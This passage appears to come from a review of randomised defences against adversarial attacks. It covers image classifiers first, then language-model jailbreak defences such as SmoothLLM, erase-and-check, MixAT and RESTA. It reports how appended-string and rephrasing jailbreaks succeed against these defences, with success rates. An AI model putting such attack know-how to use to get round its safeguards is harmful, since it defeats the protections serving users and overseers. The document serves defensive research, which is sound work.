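DiffPure's accuracy was 20 to 29 points lower when the attacker knew about the defence. The remaining accuracy is probably also an overestimate, because Guesmi and Shafique did not have enough memory to compute gradients through the whole diffusion chain, and AutoAttack again lowered accuracy less than PGD, although it should be the stronger attack.

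Purifying one image took up to 17 seconds. At that speed, an attack of 40 steps with ten draws each would need 400 passes, or nearly two hours per image, not counting the time needed to compute gradients. Gao and colleagues also said that DiffPure's computational demands and complexity made its robustness hard to establish. A defence this slow can keep a high score for years because few people have the computing resources to attack it properly.

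DRIFT itself is much faster. It places four small trained filters in front of an existing classifier and uses them at random. Training uses adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier, and loss terms that push the gradients through different filters in different directions. Guesmi and Shafique reported 48% to 57% accuracy under PGD with EOT on four ImageNet classifiers. Without the loss terms that separate the gradients, accuracy was 3% to 10%.

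So nearly all of DRIFT's measured robustness comes from making the gradients disagree. The filters may have different weaknesses, in which case a random choice among them can beat any single one, as Dbouk and Shanbhag proved. Or the average of four conflicting gradients may just be a poor attack direction, as it was in their example with two linear classifiers. An attack like theirs, which goes through the filters one at a time, would help show which explanation is right, and it is practical with only four filters.

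DRIFT's lead over adversarial training also calls for caution, because the comparison used a very weak version of adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-v2 kept only 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best networks on RobustBench keep 62% at the same radius. Many of the reported accuracies are also multiples of 1/189, so the test set may have had only 189 images. If it did, each figure near 50% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. There appears to be no independent test of DRIFT.

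### An oscillator network from 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most striking recent claim for a randomised network. It replaces the usual units of an image network with small coupled oscillators, which pull their neighbours towards a common rhythm. A disturbance to a few oscillators is meant to die out because the rest pull them back. Each run starts the oscillators in a random state. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and is then trained on labelled images in the ordinary way. The full method, oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), uses no adversarial examples.

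On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, OPL kept 76.6% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Habibi and colleagues list 71.3% for DiffPure under a similar test, and the best adversarially trained network has 75.3% under standard AutoAttack. Training OPL took about 1/358 of the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their network.

Habibi and colleagues ran more checks than most developers do:

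| Attack | Oscillators only | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack for randomised defences, 20 draws | 65.0% | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | – | 76.1% |
| Square Attack | – | 81.8% |
| PGD transferred from a ResNet-50 | 67.1% | 70.6% |

The attacker made the images in the last row for an ordinary ResNet-50, knowing nothing about the oscillator network, yet they lowered its accuracy six points more than the white-box attack did. In the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, the white-box attack lowered accuracy 18 points more than the transferred one. A transferred attack that outperforms a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking. The same pattern appears under ℓ2 attacks, where OPL kept 82.1% accuracy against white-box PGD and 78.5% against transferred images.

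Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the transferred result is lower and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. They also note that Square Attack, a black-box method, did less damage than AutoAttack, as it should. But Square Attack is a weaker check on a random network than the transferred images, because only Square Attack depends on the network's noisy outputs.

OPL's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.6%, below both of the figures it seemed to beat. The benefit of the predictive training also shrinks, from 11.7 points under AutoAttack to 3.5 on the transferred images. True robust accuracy can be far lower than an AutoAttack score. The defence proposed by Sitawarin and colleagues kept 88.6% under the same version of AutoAttack but only 6.3% under a better attack.

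The randomness may not matter much here, because a version with fixed starting states scored 76.8% in a separate set of runs, although its training settings differed slightly from those of the main network. If that score is reliable, outside researchers can study the fixed version and avoid the difficulties of attacking a random network. They could also investigate why changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.1% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%, which Habibi and colleagues can only partly explain. If an accuracy near 70% did hold up, it would still be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples.

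### Attackers with few queries

Randomness has worked better against attackers who can see only the network's outputs. A score-based attacker makes a small change to the image and checks whether the correct class's score falls. Suppose the change lowers that score by 0.01, but random noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.05. A single comparison then correctly shows a decrease only 56% of the time. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.005, the attacker has to average 200 pairs of readings, which takes 400 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries allows only 25 such comparisons. A white-box attacker has a large advantage because a single gradient covers every pixel.

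*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker 1,000 queries per image. Each defence was applied to an ordinary ResNet-18, which a white-box attacker could fool easily. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded at an ℓ∞ radius of 12.75/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Success, ℓ∞ | Success, ℓ2 |
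|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Noise on the input, σ = 0.01 | 1 point | 80.5% | 24.9% |
| Noise on the class scores | 0.6 points | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Random logit scaling | 0 | 47.3% | 12.8% |
| AAA (fixed distortion of the scores) | 0.1 points | 43.4% | 9.8% |
| Gradient confusion (fixed distortion of the scores) | 0 | 30.7% | 4.2% |

Input noise far weaker than any used in the smoothing experiments cut the ℓ2 attack's success rate from 88% to 25%. Adding such noise takes little computation and no training.

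*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) takes this further by multiplying all the class scores by one random positive number before converting them to probabilities. The order of the classes never changes, so clean accuracy stays the same, but the confidence the attacker sees varies at random. With a limit of 10,000 queries, this reduced the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 100% to 43%. Confidence also became less trustworthy, as the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 2.7% to about 4% or more, depending on the range of the multiplier.

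An attacker can respond to randomness by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the effect of this for different numbers of repeats. The middle column uses multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000.

| Queries averaged per step | Success against random logit scaling | Success against input noise, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 57% |
| 10 | 43% | 83% |
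| 25 | 76% | 97% |
| 100 | 73% | 84% |

Averaging roughly doubles the success rate. More averaging stops helping beyond a point, presumably because each step uses more of a fixed budget, which leaves fewer steps. Averaging is a general method, so an attack designed for this defence might do better. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough observations could remove the effect of the randomness, but argue that the repeated queries would make the attack easier to notice.

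Scaling makes the original network's adversarial examples harder to find but removes none of them, because it never changes a label. It does not hinder attackers who see only labels or who transfer images from another network. Adding it to an adversarially trained network would not change that network's white-box robust accuracy.

Javeri and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the scaling paper, prefer to avoid randomness because attackers can average it away. Their gradient confusion method computes a fixed distortion of the probabilities that points the attacker in a misleading direction. On ImageNet, when Square Attack averaged ten queries, it succeeded 24% of the time against gradient confusion and 36% against random scaling. Random scaling did better against a different adaptive attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress and succeeded 24% of the time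 against random scaling and 30% against gradient confusion. That attack had already raised the success rate against AAA, another fixed distortion, from 46% to 81%, though the average number of queries per successful attempt rose from about 115 to more than 2,900. Fixed and random distortions both seem to slow this kind of attacker, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone limits or monitors the queries.

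The advantage also depends on what the attacker knows. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker who works out which random transformations a service uses can average over them on their own computer, unless the service keeps changing the transformations.

Attackers who prepare images in advance on another network are a separate case. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, assume this kind of attacker in a system that keeps learning from the images it receives. They make several random variants of each image, discard the one whose features agree least with the others, and take a weighted average of the remaining predictions. They report better resistance to transferred PGD attacks. But every variant includes a blur or similar filter, so the benefit may come from removing fine detail rather than from the randomness. In Zheltonozhskii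 and colleagues' tests, networks with noisy weights did worse on transferred images than networks trained with plain adversarial training.

Randomness can even help an attacker who needs only one success. If a network misclassifies an altered image on 5% of its runs, an attacker who submits the image 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. A fixed network that classifies the image correctly will do so all 20 times. Sitawarin and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect on Imagenette. Under standard AutoAttack, their defence had 85.5% accuracy when averaged over repeated tests, but 77.3% when any single error during the attack counted as a failure. Voting over many runs makes such errors rarer, but it also gives the attacker steadier scores to learn from.

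## Experiments on language models: the three families applied to text

A language model generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the usual counterpart of a misclassified image is an answer that the model should have refused to give. Researchers call a prompt that produces such an answer a jailbreak. All three families of defence have versions for text, but few experiments show how they work together.

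A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No norm describes attacks on such a sequence well. An attacker can replace, add or delete a token, but can't move it by 8/255. The change doesn't have to be small either, because someone who types a harmful request has nobody to hide it from. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, note that the added text can be longer than the request.

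Attack success is also harder to measure. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful, then report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Luo and Han (2026) explain in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that studies calculate this rate differently. If a model gives a harmful answer on 10% of independent attempts, the rate is 10% when each attempt is counted separately, but 65% when an attack counts as successful if at least one of ten attempts works.

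The counterpart of clean accuracy is usefulness on ordinary requests. It includes over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

### Adversarial training on prompts and internal vectors

Adversarial training for language models usually minimises a loss of this form, which *MixAT* (2025) takes from earlier work:

$$\mathbb E\big[\log P_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid\hat x)-\log P_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid\hat x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

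Here x̂ is a harmful request that an attack has altered to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The first two terms make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests x with good answers y, because otherwise the model could satisfy the first two terms by refusing every request.

Methods differ mainly in what the attack may alter. Training on altered text is slow because each attack has to search through discrete tokens. One such method, R2D2, took more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead alters the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Most altered embeddings match no real text, but the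 resulting robustness partly carries over to attacks that use real text.

Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the model's hidden activations, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) alters using PGD within an ℓ2 limit. Where the defence is applied also matters. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), defending the last 20 tokens of the prompt instead of only the last one cut the success rate of an attack that appends text from 61% to 26%, with no change in clean accuracy. Defending late layers worked less well, probably because the attack's effect had already spread by then.

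MixAT first rephrases a harmful request and then alters the embeddings of the rephrased version. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between the two attacks. The table compares the two methods on two small open models. "Broken" is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of seven tests, including simply asking. "Compliance" is the share of harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, that the model answered.

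| Training | Zephyr-7B, broken | Zephyr-7B, compliance | Llama 3 8B, broken | Llama 3 8B, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Altered embeddings only | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rephrased requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

On Zephyr-7B, training on altered embeddings protects 32.5% of requests from every attack, and training on rephrasings protects 22.5%. DualAT, which combines the two, protects 77.5%, more than the sum of the separate figures. Part of the reason is that a request counts as protected only if every attack on it fails. Embedding training alone let through 12.5% of attacks that append text but 55% of those from one rephrasing method, while rephrasing training alone let through 55% of the appended-text attacks and 15% of the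 rephrasing attacks. Each method largely closes the gap the other leaves, but the score stays low until both gaps are closed. Both methods are explicit regularisation, so DualAT combines defences within one family.

The test had only 40 harmful requests, so MixAT's lead over DualAT on Zephyr-7B amounts to three requests. The drop in compliance is much larger. MixAT made Llama 3 8B refuse 60% of the harmless requests on XSTest. A researcher who checked only MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, would miss most of this damage, because the model's score fell by less than two points.

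MixAT cost about $11 to train on Zephyr-7B, compared with $20 for embedding training and $192 for R2D2. As with images, the attacks had to be updated as the model changed during training. When the developers generated all the attacks in advance from the original Llama 3 model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

### SmoothLLM step by step

Adversarial training needs access to the model's weights. Smoothing does not, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted it to prompts in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that the strings which automated attacks append to a request are fragile, and often stop working when a few characters change. Their defence has five steps:

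1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. Take a majority vote of the marks.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call an appended string k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works whenever fewer do. If α is the probability that a random copy changes enough characters, then the system returns a harmless answer with probability

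$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Their attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the appended string. At q = 10%, each copy has 16 replaced characters, and about nine of those fall in the string. The formula then gives these results for ten copies:

| Changes needed to stop the attack (k) | One copy stops it | The vote stops it |
|---|---|---|
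| 5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 12 | 9% | less than 0.1% |

The vote strengthens whichever outcome is more common, so an attack that already succeeds on most altered copies becomes even more reliable. The text guarantee also relies on an assumption about k, which a defender can't observe. The image theorem needs no such assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting a small share ε of heavily altered copies still produce a harmful answer, but ε, like k, is a property of the attack.

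SmoothLLM worked very well against the attacks that inspired it. GCG, a widely used automated attack that appends text, succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% with more than six copies. Even two copies, which require only one extra query, cut them to 13.9% and 3.1% at q = 10%. Rephrased requests have no fragile string to break, and SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of one rephrasing attack on Vicuna and GPT-4. *EvoDefense* (2026) later found attack success rates against SmoothLLM from 0% to 57.5%, depending on the model and the attack.

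Robey and colleagues also tried attacks prepared on a stand-in for the smoothed system, but these did no better than ordinary attacks. As with randomised image defences, outside researchers may find stronger attacks.

The altered characters make ordinary prompts harder to read. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier noise, at q = 20%, the model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, which several judges wrongly count as a jailbreak.

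Robey and colleagues report a variant that avoids the loss of performance on one instruction-following benchmark. It returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt unless every altered copy gets a harmful answer. As described, this rule would let fragile attacks through, because the altered copies would get harmless answers and the model would then answer the original attack. The description probably omits a further check.

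Later systems try to preserve the meaning of the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) takes a vote over rewritten versions of the prompt, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the prompt after disrupting it.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, provides a guarantee that does not depend on fragility. It uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To defend against appended text, it removes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter after each removal. The system rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

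If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The system therefore rejects the attack if the filter recognises the original as harmful. This means certified accuracy is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on harmful requests, and measuring it doesn't require running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of harmful requests and let 97% of safe ones through.

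Erase-and-check takes its structure from smoothing, but it uses no random noise and rejects a prompt if any single check flags it, rather than by majority vote. It needs more checks as the attacker gains freedom. For a 50-token prompt, 20 appended tokens require 21 checks, and a block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere requires up to 1,000. If the attacker can scatter three tokens through the prompt, 20,876 checks are needed. The guarantee does not cover rephrasing, because erasing tokens from a rephrased prompt cannot recover the original request. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) adds that the guarantees for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check apply to single prompts, not conversations.

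### Noise inside the model

Implicit regularisation has the least evidence for text. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) considers adding noise to the prompt, the embeddings or a middle layer, again assuming that successful jailbreaks are fragile. Noise does little against jailbreaks that are not fragile. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images. It safely handled 6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark without a defence, 1% to 7% with random changes to the text or image, and 20% with safety fine-tuning.

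Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) combined embedding noise with smoothing in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. Their system, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the prompt's embeddings. The model predicts the next token of the answer from each copy, and RESTA uses the most common prediction. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the original embeddings, both to save computation and because an answer that begins with a refusal usually remains one. The table gives results for Vicuna-13B, where the win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of a reference model.

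| Defence | Success of appended text | Success of rephrasing | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% |

When Hase and colleagues kept RESTA's vote but altered characters instead of embeddings, attacks using appended text succeeded 44% of the time, so it matters where the noise is added. This comparison does not separate the benefit of the noise from that of the vote. The attack prompts also came from a public collection, so they were not tailored to RESTA. Accuracy on a strict test of following instructions fell from 47% to 27.5% with RESTA and to 24% with SmoothLLM.

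Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so their answers to the same prompt can vary. The MixAT paper reports that increasing this randomness in its Llama 3 model barely changed the average attack success rate but raised the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. Repeated attempts also make attacks on randomised image classifiers more likely to succeed.

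### Two families in one language model

Very few experiments apply two of the families to one language model and score each alone as well as both together. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. They train the model to recognise harmful requests from incomplete prompts, then hide a random selection of tokens in each copy of a prompt and take a vote across the copies. This is the text version of noise training followed by smoothing. They report that the GCG attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but give no result for the training or the vote alone.

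The paper's certificates are also wrong. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to reverse even a unanimous vote. The system therefore can't certify robustness to even one changed token, as the inequality in the paper's proof confirms, yet the paper reports a median certified radius of eight tokens. Keeping only 10% of the tokens would certify robustness to at most six changed tokens, not the reported 28, and accuracy on MMLU would fall to 34%. The paper also reports conflicting figures for ordinary accuracy, with 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same benchmark and setting.

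Results from erase-and-check weakly suggest that training for the test-time procedure helps. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model than Llama 2, as the filter, and included shortened safe prompts in its training data. DistilBERT certified 100% of harmful requests and passed 98% of safe ones, better than Llama 2 on both counts. But Llama 2 had no special training as a filter, so the shortened prompts may not explain the improvement.

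Luo and Han tested defences separately and in combination, which is the comparison needed for the three families, but they used filters and changes to the prompt. They left out training and list no smoothing method in their results. Two of the prompt changes, SR and ICD, reduced attack success by an average of 18.1% and 12.1% when used alone. Applying ICD and then SR reduced it by 30.5%, about the sum, but the reverse order reduced it by only 21.9%, so the order of defences can determine whether their gains add up or overlap.

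Luo and Han's strongest system reduced attack success by 97.4%, added 2.2 seconds per answer and used filters with 43 billion parameters in total. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected about 8% of harmless XSTest requests, up from none. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, so an attacker who targeted the filters might do better.

A direct test of explicit regularisation combined with smoothing would take fairly little work, because the MixAT models are public and SmoothLLM works with any model without retraining. The test would also have to measure over-refusal, since every attack test counts a refusal as a success for the defence.
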